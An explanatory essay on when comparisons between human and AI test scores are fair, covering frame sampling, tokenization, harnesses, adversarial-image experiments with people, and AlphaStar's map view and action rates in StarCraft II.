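# When human and AI perception differ, what counts as a fair comparison

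## What a human comparison claims, and how each side receives the test

Researchers often measure an AI model by giving it a test that people have also taken and comparing the scores. Claims that a model is "near human" or "superhuman" at a task usually rest on such a comparison. However, the two sides often receive the test in different forms. A person watches a film, while a model receives a few still pictures taken from it. A person reads letters, while a language model receives numbers that stand for pieces of words. Whichever side scores lower, the gap may come from its abilities or from the material the testers gave it, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which.

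*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes an evaluation as a test in which an AI system receives an input and a grader applies set rules to the output. A benchmark is a fixed collection of such tests that many groups can use to score their models.

A human baseline is the test score of a stated group of people, used for comparison with a model's score. The baseline depends heavily on who is in the group. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Many published baselines fall well short of that. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) cites a review that found small convenience samples, and test sets that differed between the people and the models.

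How the group took the test also matters, but benchmark reports rarely describe it. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 101 reports that introduce benchmarks of questions about images. Fifty-two gave no human baseline. Of the others, one stated a time limit for its human participants and one stated the screen resolution. They then ran their own experiment on 960 such questions. Of the 20 models they tested, 13 scored above people who saw each image for 80 milliseconds, but only 6 scored above people who read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of models' chemical and biological abilities, calls for developers to disclose any important differences between the AI evaluation and the human one.

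The harness, the software around a model in a test, is the model's counterpart to the screen and the clock. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) defines the harness as everything outside the model itself: the standing instructions, the tools the model can call, the way results come back to it, and the way a long conversation gets trimmed. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison of harnesses on medical tasks, formally defines a harness as a triple of procedures, h = (C, U, T). At each step, C selects the instructions, tool descriptions and history that go to the model. The model responds, U carries out the response and updates the record, and the loop runs until T signals a stop. The grader scores the whole run, so the score describes the pair (m, h), a model m inside a harness h, rather than m alone.

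### A clip, a word and a long game

Suppose a test item is a ten-second clip in which a lamp in the background flashes once, for three-tenths of a second, and the question is whether the lamp flashed. At 30 frames a second, the clip contains 300 frames, and the lamp is lit in nine of them. A person watching the clip may miss the flash by looking elsewhere, but all nine frames are shown to them.

A model usually receives the clip through frame sampling, in which software takes still images from the video at intervals and passes on only those. Google's *Video understanding*, the developer documentation for its Gemini models, gives a default of one frame per second, so the model gets ten of the clip's 300 frames. An event that lasts d seconds, in a video sampled r times a second, has a d × r chance of appearing in a sampled frame, up to a maximum of 1. For the lamp's flash that chance is 0.3,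 so in seven cases out of ten the model receives only pictures of an unlit lamp. According to the documentation, fast action may lose detail at this rate. Sampling four frames a second would catch the flash every time, but each frame uses 66 or 258 units of input, depending on the resolution, so the video would take up four times as much input.

Developers can change the frame rate, and since September 2026 some Gemini models can also change it themselves. *Introducing agentic video understanding with Gemini* (Doshi and Lučić, 2026) describes a mode in which the model searches the video, selects the parts relevant to the question and requests them at a higher rate. Doshi and Lučić report accuracy gains of up to 7%. One frame per second is still the default, so the same model may receive the same clip in two quite different forms depending on one line of a developer's code.

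A person counting the r's in "strawberry" looks at ten letters, while a language model receives tokens, the units in which it takes in and produces text. A token can be a single character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary, which typically has between 50,000 and 200,000 entries (Barolo, *From Tokens To Agents*, 2026). The tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-4 splits "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry", which are numbered 496, 675 and 15717 (*How many Rs are in the word strawberry?*, blog post, 2024).

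The token number 15717 doesn't show that the text it stands for contains two r's. The model must have learned that in training, along with the fact that the text for 496 contains one. The split is also somewhat arbitrary. With a space in front, the whole word can be a single token, and a different model may split it elsewhere. Roberts, Han and Albanie (2026) found in *How Long Is a Piece of String?* that "antidisestablishmentarianism" takes four to nine tokens across the tokenizers they compared.

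In a long game, the two sides differ in what they retain from earlier play. A person three hours in remembers much of the game, though selectively and with mistakes, and the testers don't have to arrange for this. A model has what it learned in training and whatever is in its context window, the text and images it can take into account at one time. Developers measure the window in tokens, and it must hold the model's output as well as its input. A million-token window holds about three hours of video at Gemini's low resolution, or one hour at high resolution. If each move used 4,000 tokens for the screen and the model's reasoning about it, the same window would be full after 250 moves.

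When input is too large, OpenAI advises shortening it, removing parts, dividing it or summarising it. In a game, the harness does this. Suppose that at move 12 the player saw the code for a locked door. If the summary written at move 250 leaves the code out, the model won't have it when it reaches the door at move 300. A person might also have forgotten the code, or might have written it down if the testers allowed paper.

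### Information loss and recoding

A wrong answer about the lamp supports different conclusions from a wrong answer about the strawberry. Two clips that are identical except that the lamp flashes between two sampled frames in one of them yield the same ten pictures. The correct answer is "yes" for one clip and "no" for the other, but a test taker that receives only the pictures has no grounds for answering the two differently, however able it is. This is information loss, because what the answer depends on never reaches the test taker.

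With "strawberry", the model receives all the information it needs, but it does not see the individual letters. The tokenizer can turn 496, 675, 15717 back into the original ten letters without error, so words with different spellings do not share a sequence of numbers. This is recoding, where the needed information reaches the test taker in a form that makes it harder or easier to use. A commenter on *LLMs Can't See Pixels or Characters*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, points out that someone who hears the word cannot see its letters either, but can recall the spelling and count. Recoding can often be undone easily. Typing the word with spaces between the letters gives each letter its own token, and in the 2024 blog post ChatGPT then counted correctly, though the blogger had had mixed success with the trick before.

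The difference can be stated exactly in information theory. In Claude Shannon's standard measure, the information an input carries about an answer is how much it would reduce the uncertainty of a reader with unlimited computing power. Processing an input can never increase this quantity, a result known as the data processing inequality. Frame sampling is a form of processing, so the ten frames carry at most as much information as the clip, and no later processing of the frames can restore information that sampling removed.

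Shannon's measure does not register recoding at all. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, point out that an encrypted message carries exactly as much Shannon information as the plain text, since unlimited computing would break the code, although to any actual reader the encrypted version is close to worthless. They propose measuring information relative to a family V of prediction methods that the reader is able to use. Let H_V(Y) be the smallest average error, on a logarithmic scale, that methods in V can reach when predicting the answer Y without seeing the input, and H_V(Y|X) the smallest they can reach after seeing the input X. The usable information is the difference:

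I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

For a yes-or-no question with even odds, a reader without the input has one bit of uncertainty. If the plain text settles the question, it gives that reader one bit of usable information. The encrypted text gives the same reader no usable information, although its Shannon information is still one bit. If the lamp's flashes always fall between the sampled frames, the frames provide zero bits on both measures for every reader. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) builds on this idea to estimate how hard a set of test items is for a given family of models.

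In the long game, deleting the early moves loses information, while a summary recodes the facts it keeps and loses the rest. People can lose information too. Kang and colleagues found that 13 of 14 models of one type correctly answered an item about a small detail in a large image, while at most two of five people did under any viewing condition. The researchers suspect that the detail was too small to make out on a screen of fixed size.

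Psychologists and linguists distinguish performance, which is what a system does in a given test, from competence, which is its internal capacity. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone gives the example of a native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday." The performance is faulty, but the speaker knows the verb. An English speaker who cannot follow a conversation in Mandarin usually lacks the competence. If a test input has lost information that the answer depends on, a wrong answer is not evidence about competence. If the input was only recoded, a wrong answer may still reflect a lack of competence, because working around an awkward form may be part of the competence being tested.

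### Three standards of fairness

People who call a comparison fair or unfair tend to have one of three standards in mind, but do not always say which. The table shows what each standard would require in the three examples.

| Standard | The clip | "strawberry" | The long game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customary input | The person watches the film; the model gets ten frames | The person sees letters; the model gets token numbers | The person remembers; the model has what its harness keeps |
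| Matched input | Both get the same ten frames | Both get the same token numbers | Both get the same shortened record |
| Same usable information | Both can tell whether the lamp flashed | Both get the letters in a form they can use | Both can get at any earlier move they need |

Under the customary-input standard, each side takes the test in the form in which it normally receives such material. This requires no artificial version of the test, and the scores describe roughly how people and models perform in everyday use. ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games, is usually run this way, with people playing on a coloured screen and models playing from grids of numbers. However, a software update can change the form a model normally receives, as happened with Gemini and video, and a gap in scores reflects both the test taker's ability and how well the material is delivered to it.

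Matched input means that people and models get the same material in the same amount. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* asks for something close to this. It says people should do the tasks "under the same conditions" as the AI systems, including the same instructions, response format and access to tools. That list does not settle whether a film and ten frames of it count as the same condition. A strict match rules out different input as an explanation for the gap, but it can also produce an absurd test. For example, a person given the token IDs "496, 675, 15717" can't count the r's without the vocabulary list. Similarly, testing people on ten stills gives a baseline for looking at stills, which may be a poor guide to how well they follow films.

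The third standard lets each side receive the test in a different form, provided that both can use the facts on which the answer depends. It fits the intuition that a blind candidate who reads an exam in Braille is sitting the same exam. But whether information is usable depends on the reader, and someone has to decide what the reader ought to be able to use. If a model fails to count the letters inside a token, testers will disagree about whether to blame the token or the model. A tester who applied the standard generously enough could excuse any failure by calling the input unusable.

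### Three kinds of claim

People disagree about whether a comparison is fair partly because they disagree about what it is for. A capacity claim is about what a mind or model can do in principle, such as follow events in a video. A system claim is about what a product does as built, for example that a model with a particular harness and one frame per second misses most flashes lasting three-tenths of a second. An outcome claim is about the results of using the product, such as how many faulty machines a factory would overlook if it relied on the product to watch their warning lights.

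Readers easily mistake one kind of claim for another because benchmark results are usually published under the model's name. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) criticises reading the same figure as a property of the model, a measure of the field's progress and a guide to what a deployed agent will do. In its example, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on a benchmark of programming tasks under a standardised harness and 55.4% under Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness. Both figures are sound as system claims, but neither is the model's capacity itself, and the higher one is not obviously the better estimate of it.

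The spread can be much wider. *What Does a Harness Buy?* cites a study in which one harness scored 19.1% when minimal software connected it to the benchmark and 73.4% with the full connection. No fixed correction would work for all models, because a harness can raise one model's score and lower another's.

Outcome claims need yet another kind of evidence. Anthropic's guide gives the example of an agent that ends its run by saying a flight has been booked, when the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. A customer has no reason to care whether the agent read the airline's page as a picture or as text, but consistency matters a great deal. By Anthropic's arithmetic, an agent that succeeds in 75% of single attempts has only about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row.

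## Photographs seen for a fraction of a second

Vision scientists tried to make tests of humans and machines more equal years before language models could process images. By the late 2010s, convolutional neural networks, the image classifiers then in common use, named the objects in ordinary photographs about as accurately as adults did. They also made mistakes that seemed impossible for a person. Researchers could get a network to label a patch of coloured static "armadillo", or an orange with a slightly altered surface "power drill". Inputs designed to cause such mistakes are called adversarial examples, and many researchers took them as proof that networks and people process images in fundamentally different ways.

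Firestone, a psychologist at Johns Hopkins University, argued in 2020 that this did not follow. He began with an example from developmental psychology. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing of gravity, but in puppet shows they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on something. Poor control of their hands had hidden their knowledge. Removing an obstacle to performance can also confirm a difference in ability. Chimpanzees may have the wrong vocal tract for speaking English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with sign language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which made it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language.

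People and networks work under different constraints. Human sight is sharp only near the centre of gaze, while a network can receive an image that is equally sharp all over. A person may describe a picture in any words, while a classifier has to pick from a fixed list. Firestone concludes that a difference in behaviour is good evidence of a difference in capacity only after testers have allowed for such constraints. He calls comparisons that do this "species-fair" and gives three ways to make them: put human limits on the machine, put machine limits on people, or give each side the version of the task that suits it. The first two are steps toward matched input, while the third comes closer to the standard of equal usable information.

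### A 63-millisecond look

Firestone's example of limiting the machine comes from *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018). Many adversarial alterations are invisible to people, and some are smaller than the smallest step of brightness that a standard image file can record. Those never reach the screen, so a person looking at it doesn't get the information needed to notice them.

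Elsayed and colleagues therefore looked for alterations that the human eye would not blur away. They put a filter in front of their networks that blurred each image increasingly towards its edges, roughly as the retina does. Then they adjusted the pixels until an ensemble of ten networks classified a cat as a dog, or a spider as a snake. The largest change to any pixel was 32 on a scale of 0 to 255, which is visible on a screen but leaves the animal recognisable.

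Thirty-eight people then saw the pictures for 63 milliseconds each (71 in some sessions). Ten flashes of random pattern followed each picture to cut off further visual processing, and participants pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog". They made more mistakes on altered pictures than on clean ones. In the cat-and-dog sessions, 29 of 35 people did worse on the altered pictures.

That might only mean that noise makes a picture harder to see, so the experiment had two controls. In one, the researchers turned the alteration upside down before adding it, which kept its statistics but broke its fit with the picture. People made fewer mistakes on these pictures, though the difference was clear only for pets and vegetables and was marginal for spiders and snakes. In the other, the researchers took a picture of neither a dog nor a cat, such as an aeroplane, altered it toward one of the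 two, and offered only "dog" and "cat" as answers. People chose the targeted animal more than half the time, so the alteration was pushing their errors in the same direction as the networks' errors.

Firestone credits the artificial retina, but the experiment doesn't isolate its effect. No group of participants saw alterations made without it, and Elsayed and colleagues examine its removal only in a preliminary way. The experiment also limited how long participants could look at each image. With unlimited time, people generally still saw the original animal.

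### Choosing from the machine's list

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2018) set out to give people a constraint similar to a classifier's. A classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, has to return one of its labels. It can't describe an image as "grey bars on a swirly background", and "crossword puzzle" may be the best label it has. Zhou and Firestone ran eight experiments, with about 1,800 online participants in all.

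The first experiment used 48 meaningless patterns that a network had labelled as familiar objects. Participants saw each pattern with the network's label and a label taken at random from another pattern, and guessed which one the network had given. They were right 74% of the time, against 50% by chance, and did better than chance on 45 of the 48 patterns (94%). The next experiment replaced the random label with the network's second-ranked label, for example "pretzel" against "bagel" for a round golden blob. Participants still tended to pick the top-ranked label, but on only 71% of the patterns.

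In another version, participants saw all 48 labels and were asked to say what each picture was. Ninety per cent of them agreed with the network more often than chance. This is weaker than it sounds, because guessing at random would match the network on about one picture in 48, so a person who matched it on two would count. The remaining experiments found similar agreement on television static, altered handwritten digits, photographs with a small patch of noise in one corner, and solid objects with altered textures.

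Zhou and Firestone do not claim that anyone recognised a bagel. A cloud can look like a dog without appearing to be one, and a classifier cannot report that difference. Some of the networks' apparent strangeness therefore came from the limited answers they could give. It is hard to say how much. Zhou and Firestone doubt that people could guess the network's label when the alteration consists of tiny changes to every pixel, as in a well-known picture of a panda that a network labels "gibbon".

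### Speech that nobody could transcribe

A similar problem arose with sound. Earlier researchers had made voice commands that a speech-recognition program recognized but people apparently could not understand. Their software removed the audio features that the program did not use, including many that human listeners need. When the researchers asked people to write down what they heard, nobody could, and the researchers reported that 0% of listeners had understood.

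In *Can you hear me now?*, Lepori and Firestone (2020) argued that transcription was not a sensitive enough test, since people often take in more than they can report. They recruited 100 people online for each of five experiments, and about three quarters passed the attention and audio checks. Every question had two possible answers, so guessing would give 50%. If a listener knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest, the expected score is k + (1 − k)/2, so k is twice the score minus one. The last column gives k for their results.

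| Task | Correct | Share known, if the rest were guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the speech from two clips, one of them the other played backwards | 70.6% | 41% |
| Say whether a single clip is speech | 62.2% | 24% |
| Choose the missing last word of a familiar phrase | 67.6% | 35% |
| The same, with the options hidden until the clip has finished | 67.8% | 36% |
| Choose the answer to a spoken sum, such as "six minus two" | 64.6% | 29% |

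In the fourth experiment, people who played the clip only once still chose the right word 69.8% of the time, so they were not just replaying it to listen for a word they had read. The results clearly refute the figure of 0%. Garbling had destroyed some of the information that human listeners could use and left some of it in an awkward form, but a transcription test could not distinguish this partial loss from complete loss.

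Lepori and Firestone's further suggestion that listeners to the sums could understand essentially every word seems too strong, because someone who catches only "six minus" can already rule out an answer of eight. The familiar phrases were also the 20 that an earlier group had found easiest to identify as speech. The program was an older kind that did not use a neural network, so the experiments are better evidence about how to test people than about how people compare with today's systems.

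### Three repaired comparisons

Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020) turned such worries into a checklist in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*. They advise researchers to isolate the mechanism they are studying, align the test conditions, separate what is sufficient for a task from what is necessary, check whether a result holds under new conditions, and avoid attributing human habits to machines. On the last point, they cite Dujmović and colleagues, who showed that the choice of pictures and labels can greatly affect whether people seem to agree with networks. That caution applies directly to the label-guessing experiments. Funke, Borowski and colleagues then corrected three comparisons they had chosen themselves.

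Ullman and colleagues tested how little of a picture a viewer needs to recognise an object. They cropped photographs, or lowered their resolution, step by step until most people could no longer name the object. Human recognition dropped suddenly from one step to the next, and the "recognition gap" measures the size of that drop. If 90% of people recognise one crop and 20% recognise the next one down, the gap is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. On the same crops, the average gap was 0.71 for people and 0.14 for computer vision programs. Ullman and colleagues concluded that human vision uses features and processes that the programs lack.

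However, people's answers had determined which crops were in the test. Funke and colleagues used a similar search to find a network's own smallest recognisable crops, and its gap was 0.99. Firestone uses this as the example of fitting the task to each side. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the human one is a share of people and the other is a single network's estimated probability of the right label. The network was also a newer one. Still, a network's recognition can also collapse suddenly, and the remaining difference is that people and networks rely on different parts of the picture.

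Firestone thought one difference between people and networks had survived every correction, as Nim's failure with grammar had. Kim and colleagues had trained networks on simple line drawings. The networks learned to tell whether one shape enclosed another, but could hardly learn to tell whether two shapes were the same. On one same-or-different problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still near chance after a million. Kim and colleagues suspected that the task needs feedback, in which later stages of processing send signals back to earlier ones.

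Funke and colleagues tested ResNet-50, a larger network without feedback that had been pretrained on ImageNet photographs. It reached high accuracy on all 23 problems in the set when trained on 28,000 examples, but with only 1,000 it still did worse on sameness than on spatial relations. Firestone's paper mentions the result in a footnote and calls the method inefficient. Funke and colleagues reply that people come to the test with a lifetime of seeing, so the number of examples is not a fair measure either. The claim that such networks cannot judge sameness has been refuted, but whether they are inherently slower to learn it is still open, because nobody can test an adult who has never seen anything before.

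In the remaining case, people and machines at first looked similar. People told closed outlines from open ones 88% of the time, and a ResNet-50 trained on the task scored 99.95%. But the network's accuracy fell almost to chance when the researchers changed the colour or thickness of the lines, so its high score did not show that it had learned what a closed outline is. A second network, limited to patches of 33 by 33 pixels, could not follow an outline around the image but still scored close to 90%, because a loose end on a short line often gave the open outlines away. A fairer test can therefore make people and machines look less alike, as it did here.

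### What a handicap proves

An obvious objection to limiting people in these ways is that anyone will make mistakes if the conditions are bad enough. An experiment in which hurried people score as low as a network may show only that hurried people make mistakes. The people in the 63-millisecond experiment did recover when they had time to look, and it is natural to say that the abilities in question are those of an unhurried viewer.

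The reply is that the evidence lies in which mistakes people make. Poor viewing conditions alone would not make people who see an altered aeroplane lean toward "dog" when the alteration was aimed at "dog". Researchers can test for this more generally with a statistic called error consistency. If two test takers have accuracies p₁ and p₂ and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on a share c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) of the items. Let c_obs be the share on which this actually happens. Then

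κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Two test takers who each score 70% would agree in this sense on 58% of items by chance. If they agree on 79%, κ is 0.5. A κ of zero means they agree no more often than expected by chance.

Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) used this measure in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* and found that viewing time made a large difference. They showed 24 people computer-generated objects, either upright or rotated into odd positions, and asked them to choose between two names. With unlimited time, people were right on 98.9% of the rotated objects. Their accuracy fell to 88.4% at 150 milliseconds and 69.8% at 40 milliseconds. Five image-recognition networks averaged 67.1%.

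The scores at 40 milliseconds are very close, but the errors are different. The networks tended to miss the same pictures as each other, and their errors overlapped much less with people's. They labelled a stretcher "matchstick", apparently because of its legs, while most people who saw it only briefly got it right. People had trouble with a briefly shown jellyfish that the networks identified, perhaps from the fine pattern on its body. The close match in scores is also partly a result of how the pictures were chosen. The researchers had picked nearly half of the rotated pictures because another network got them wrong, and on the other rotated pictures the five networks averaged 80%.

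The objection holds in this case, because cutting the viewing time made the scores equal without making people see like networks. A brief look can be useful for a capacity claim because it helps to locate where in the process two systems begin to differ, but each study has to show that the errors match as well as the scores. For a claim about how well people recognise objects in ordinary life, the relevant score is the one they get when they aren't rushed. Ollikka and colleagues point out that a well-known 2021 study, which found networks closing the gap with people on distorted images, gave its human participants only 200 milliseconds to see each image.

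### Current models

Most of these results come from networks that only classify images, and some do not hold for vision-language models, which take in images and text together. In the same study, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 97.7% on the rotated objects, almost level with unhurried people, but GPT-4o scored 84.8% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 62.5%. All three companies have since replaced these 2024 models.

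Kang and colleagues ran the fullest recent test, in which 153 participants answered questions about photographs under four viewing conditions. With two answers to choose from, they scored 66.9% after an 80-millisecond look and 81.0% when they read the question first and then took as long as they liked. Reading the question first added 5.2 points when people had time to look, but only 1.8 points when they did not.

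Viewing time therefore still greatly affects the human score, and it determines whether people score higher than models of middling accuracy. It doesn't change the outcome for the strongest models. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 93.5%, well above people in every condition. This doesn't prove that it sees better than people can, because participants could not zoom in. On V*, a benchmark about small details in large images, even the unhurried group scored only 60.6% on the sampled questions, while the published human score for the full benchmark is 98.95%.

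There is less support for the assumption that networks are best compared with hurried people. Six of the models encode the image separately from the question. Their errors resembled those of people who had only glimpsed the picture, but only about as much as their low accuracy would predict. The other 14 process the image and the question together. The strongest of these tended to miss the same items as people who had taken their time, and more so than accuracy alone explains. The overlap was modest, with κ about 0.4 at best, compared with 0.63 between one unhurried person and the majority of the others. The closest match for individual models also depends on the statistic used.

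Kang and colleagues also asked 12 models to predict what a person would answer after a glimpse. The instruction changed many answers, but the models' accuracy varied by at most three points across the conditions, compared with 14 for people, so prompting a model to act like a hurried viewer can't replace testing people.

It is also unclear what a matched viewing time would be. Funke and colleagues note that presentation time has no direct equivalent for a program that receives the whole image at once. Researchers have chosen quite different durations. *From Local Cues to Global Percepts* (2025) limited how long people saw the images to mimic a network without feedback, but gave them two seconds in all to respond. Ollikka and colleagues cite evidence that feedback in the human visual system begins after roughly 80 milliseconds.

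Some newer studies let people look for as long as they need and compare that time with a measure taken from the model. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (2026) records which of a model's 24 layers is the first to reach the right answer and keep it. People took longer on the problems that the model settled in later layers, from about 3.2 seconds on average for the quickest group of problems to 4.2 for the slowest. The correlation was 0.80, but it was calculated from group averages and would probably be weaker for single problems. *Do vision-language models search like humans?* (2026) uses the number of tokens a model generates while reasoning as its counterpart to people's time. It predicts that people without time to search would perform more like the models, but it does not test any such people.

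The fixed list of answers also remains a problem, though it now tends to favour the machine. In a 2025 University of Plymouth thesis, Kul found that recent models could match or beat people at sorting objects into given categories. When both had to name the objects freely, models without extra training for the task lost accuracy, while people were less affected.

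## StarCraft II: AlphaStar's view of the map and speed of play

The experiments with photographs mostly corrected for constraints that made machines look weaker or stranger than they were. In December 2018, DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, matched its program AlphaStar against two professional players of the video game StarCraft II. Here the conditions favored the machine, which received more information about the game than the players did, and in a more convenient form.

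StarCraft II is a real-time war game, so players don't take turns. Each of the two players starts with a base and a dozen workers, who gather the resources needed for buildings, research and an army. A player who has no buildings left loses. Players choose one of three races, Protoss, Terran or Zerg, each with its own units, and most professionals specialise in one. Players can see enemy forces only near their own units and buildings. A human player's screen shows only part of the map in detail, beside a small overview of the whole map, and the player has to move the detailed view, called the camera, to look elsewhere.

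A player who runs an economy while fighting on two fronts has to issue several commands a second. Speed matters most in battle, where one who controls each unit well can beat a larger army. The usual measure of speed is actions per minute (APM).

### Reading the game directly

According to DeepMind's announcement of the matches, *AlphaStar* (2019), the program received a list of the visible units and their properties directly from the game instead of viewing a screen. It saw the whole map at once, as if zoomed out, though enemy forces beyond the sight of its own units stayed hidden. It also sent its commands directly, as unit identifiers and coordinates, so it could not misclick.

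Some of this was recoding, since a person can select a unit to check its condition, while AlphaStar had the figures for every visible unit without selecting anything. In their paper on a later version, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues acknowledge that that version's interface still listed facts people must infer or remember, such as how soon a unit can attack again.

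The camera is harder to classify. A person could look at anything on the visible map, but each look took an action and a moment, and a person looking at one place was not watching the others closely. DeepMind left the camera out at first largely to save computation, because camera moves made a game two or three times as long for the program.

DeepMind limited AlphaStar's speed. The program could average up to 600 actions a minute over any five seconds, 400 over 15 seconds, 320 over 30 seconds and 300 over a full minute. DeepMind took these limits from statistics of human play. On average, AlphaStar responded 350 milliseconds after a change in the game.

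### Ten wins and a loss

On 12 December AlphaStar beat Dario Wünsch (TLO) five games to none. TLO was a professional Zerg player but had to play Protoss, the only race AlphaStar had learned. He was still good enough at Protoss for Grandmaster, the top league. A week later AlphaStar beat Grzegorz Komincz (MaNa) by the same score. MaNa specialised in Protoss and was one of the ten strongest players of that race in the world. All the games were on one map. The players met a different agent in each game, so they could not use what they had learned about the last one.

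In one notorious game against MaNa, AlphaStar built a large number of stalkers, mobile units that normally lose to the heavier immortals in MaNa's army. It attacked from three directions, controlling all three groups precisely at once, and the stalkers won. A person would have had to move the camera between the groups. In *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, an analysis for the research group AI Impacts, Korzekwa (2019) says the whole-map view made such control easier and that AlphaStar used it to great effect against MaNa.

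DeepMind announced the results on 24 January 2019, and MaNa played one more game against AlphaStar during the live broadcast. This time the agent had to move a camera, though it still received lists of units rather than a picture. MaNa won. He repeatedly sent a transport to the edge of AlphaStar's base, and the agent responded each time by marching its army back and forth.

Korzekwa gives three possible causes for the loss: trouble with the camera, too little training, or a weakness that all the agents had and that MaNa found only in his sixth game. The loss therefore does not show that the whole-map view had decided the earlier games. The camera agent had trained for seven days, about half as long as the agents that beat MaNa. In DeepMind's internal games, agents with that little training lost 94% of the time to agents with the full amount. Korzekwa also thought the camera agent coped less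 well with events on opposite sides of the map, and suspects that the camera and the short training were the main causes. A game between MaNa and an equally trained agent with the whole-map view would have helped separate their effects, but the 11 published games include no such game.

DeepMind had made a cleaner comparison internally by training two new agents, one with the whole-map view and one with the camera. The camera agent became almost as strong as the other. DeepMind also noted that AlphaStar had shifted its attention around the map about 30 times a minute, much like the professionals. It concluded that AlphaStar had won through better decisions, "rather than superior click-rate, faster reaction times, or the raw interface".

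That claim was too strong. The internal ratings came from games against other agents, which may not have learned to exploit the weakness that MaNa found within one game. Counting how often AlphaStar shifted its attention also doesn't capture the advantage of seeing everything else in the meantime, and DeepMind's argument about click rate relied on an average.

### What actions per minute leaves out

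In the ten games, AlphaStar averaged 277 actions per minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO. Five days after the announcement, DeepMind clarified that TLO's keyboard settings had inflated his figure and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

An average can hide this. Suppose a person and a machine each play for one minute that includes a five-second battle.

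| | Person | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Actions in the 55 quiet seconds | 275 | 130 |
| Actions in the 5-second battle | 25 | 50 |
| Battle actions that have an effect | 20 | 50 |
| Average over the minute | 300 APM | 180 APM |
| Rate during the battle | 300 APM | 600 APM |

The person is two-thirds faster on average, but in the battle, where speed matters most, the machine issues two and a half times as many effective commands while staying within every limit DeepMind had set. DeepMind based those limits on counts of human actions, including wasted ones, so a program that wasted few actions could use nearly the whole allowance for useful commands.

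Human players waste many of their actions. In the second game against AlphaStar, MaNa averaged 270 actions per minute (APM) with a five-second peak of 615, against 180 and 495 for AlphaStar. But Korzekwa found that MaNa reached his peaks early in the game by switching between his workers and his main building without giving either a new order, while AlphaStar reached its peaks in combat. Korzekwa also played two games against StarCraft's built-in computer opponent, one normally and one with as many pointless commands as possible. His average rose from 50 APM to 130, and the games went about equally well.

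The game's counter can also record speeds that no player could reach by making each action separately. In the later online games that Vinyals and colleagues analysed, the highest figure for a human Zerg player was 4,199 APM, or about 70 actions a second, a rate that holding down a key can produce.

Korzekwa then compared battles only, using 15 recorded games between professionals. The professionals' five-second peaks were often 550 to 600 APM outside combat but mostly 200 to 350 in combat. Excluding wasted actions and orders to factories, no professional clearly exceeded 400 to 450 in combat. AlphaStar peaked at nearly 500 or more in every game it won against MaNa, and six times it averaged over 500 for more than five seconds. One professional won a game without exceeding 215 in any battle that Korzekwa measured.

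These figures are rough because Korzekwa judged by eye when a player was mainly fighting, and the software sometimes placed events a few seconds off, which matters in five-second windows. But the difference is probably too large for such errors to explain. Korzekwa concludes that AlphaStar's speed gave it an advantage big enough to have substantially influenced the match, but that proving speed decided it is harder than many critics thought. MaNa attributed the wins more to AlphaStar's mechanics, meaning its control of units, than to its decisions.

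### The version with a camera and tighter limits

DeepMind rebuilt AlphaStar during 2019 and published the new version in *Nature* that autumn. Choi (2020) explains the reasoning behind its interface in *AlphaStar*, a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo. Choi was a joint first author of the *Nature* paper and worked on the interface in particular.

Choi argues that changing how people interact with a game changes the game itself, and may remove what made it interesting for research. Chess with no time limit becomes a much simpler problem of brute-force search. With a limit of one microsecond, it becomes a contest in writing efficient programs, with hardly any room for planning. An interface for research therefore has to be human-like, capture the game's complexity, and suit the way neural networks learn. These aims can conflict. AlphaStar kept a list of units as its input, which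 is much easier for a network to use than a picture of a battle.

Vinyals and colleagues chose the new conditions in consultation with professional players and Blizzard, the company that makes StarCraft. The agent now had to move a camera, and for visible enemy units outside the camera's view, it received only the owner, type and position. It could take at most 22 non-duplicate actions in any five seconds, where the January limit had allowed 50, and moving the camera counted as an action. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the October announcement of the new version, adds that the game's own counter could record one such action as up to three. The agent did not have to spread its 22 actions evenly. Each action came about 110 milliseconds after the observation it was based on, and the agent chose how long to wait between observations, on average 370 milliseconds.

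AlphaStar could still select any group of units anywhere on the map, which people do less flexibly. It used the same coarse grid of targets everywhere, so its aim was more accurate than a person's outside the camera's view and less accurate within it. Vinyals and colleagues say that in practice it didn't seem to exploit the extra abilities. In Rock Paper Shotgun's *We spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft*, Vinyals says AlphaStar received only information that a human camera view could in principle show, although it received it as numbers. TLO's example of where this might help was an army of 32 units facing one of 31, where AlphaStar might work out that it had the advantage, but he thought such cases marginal.

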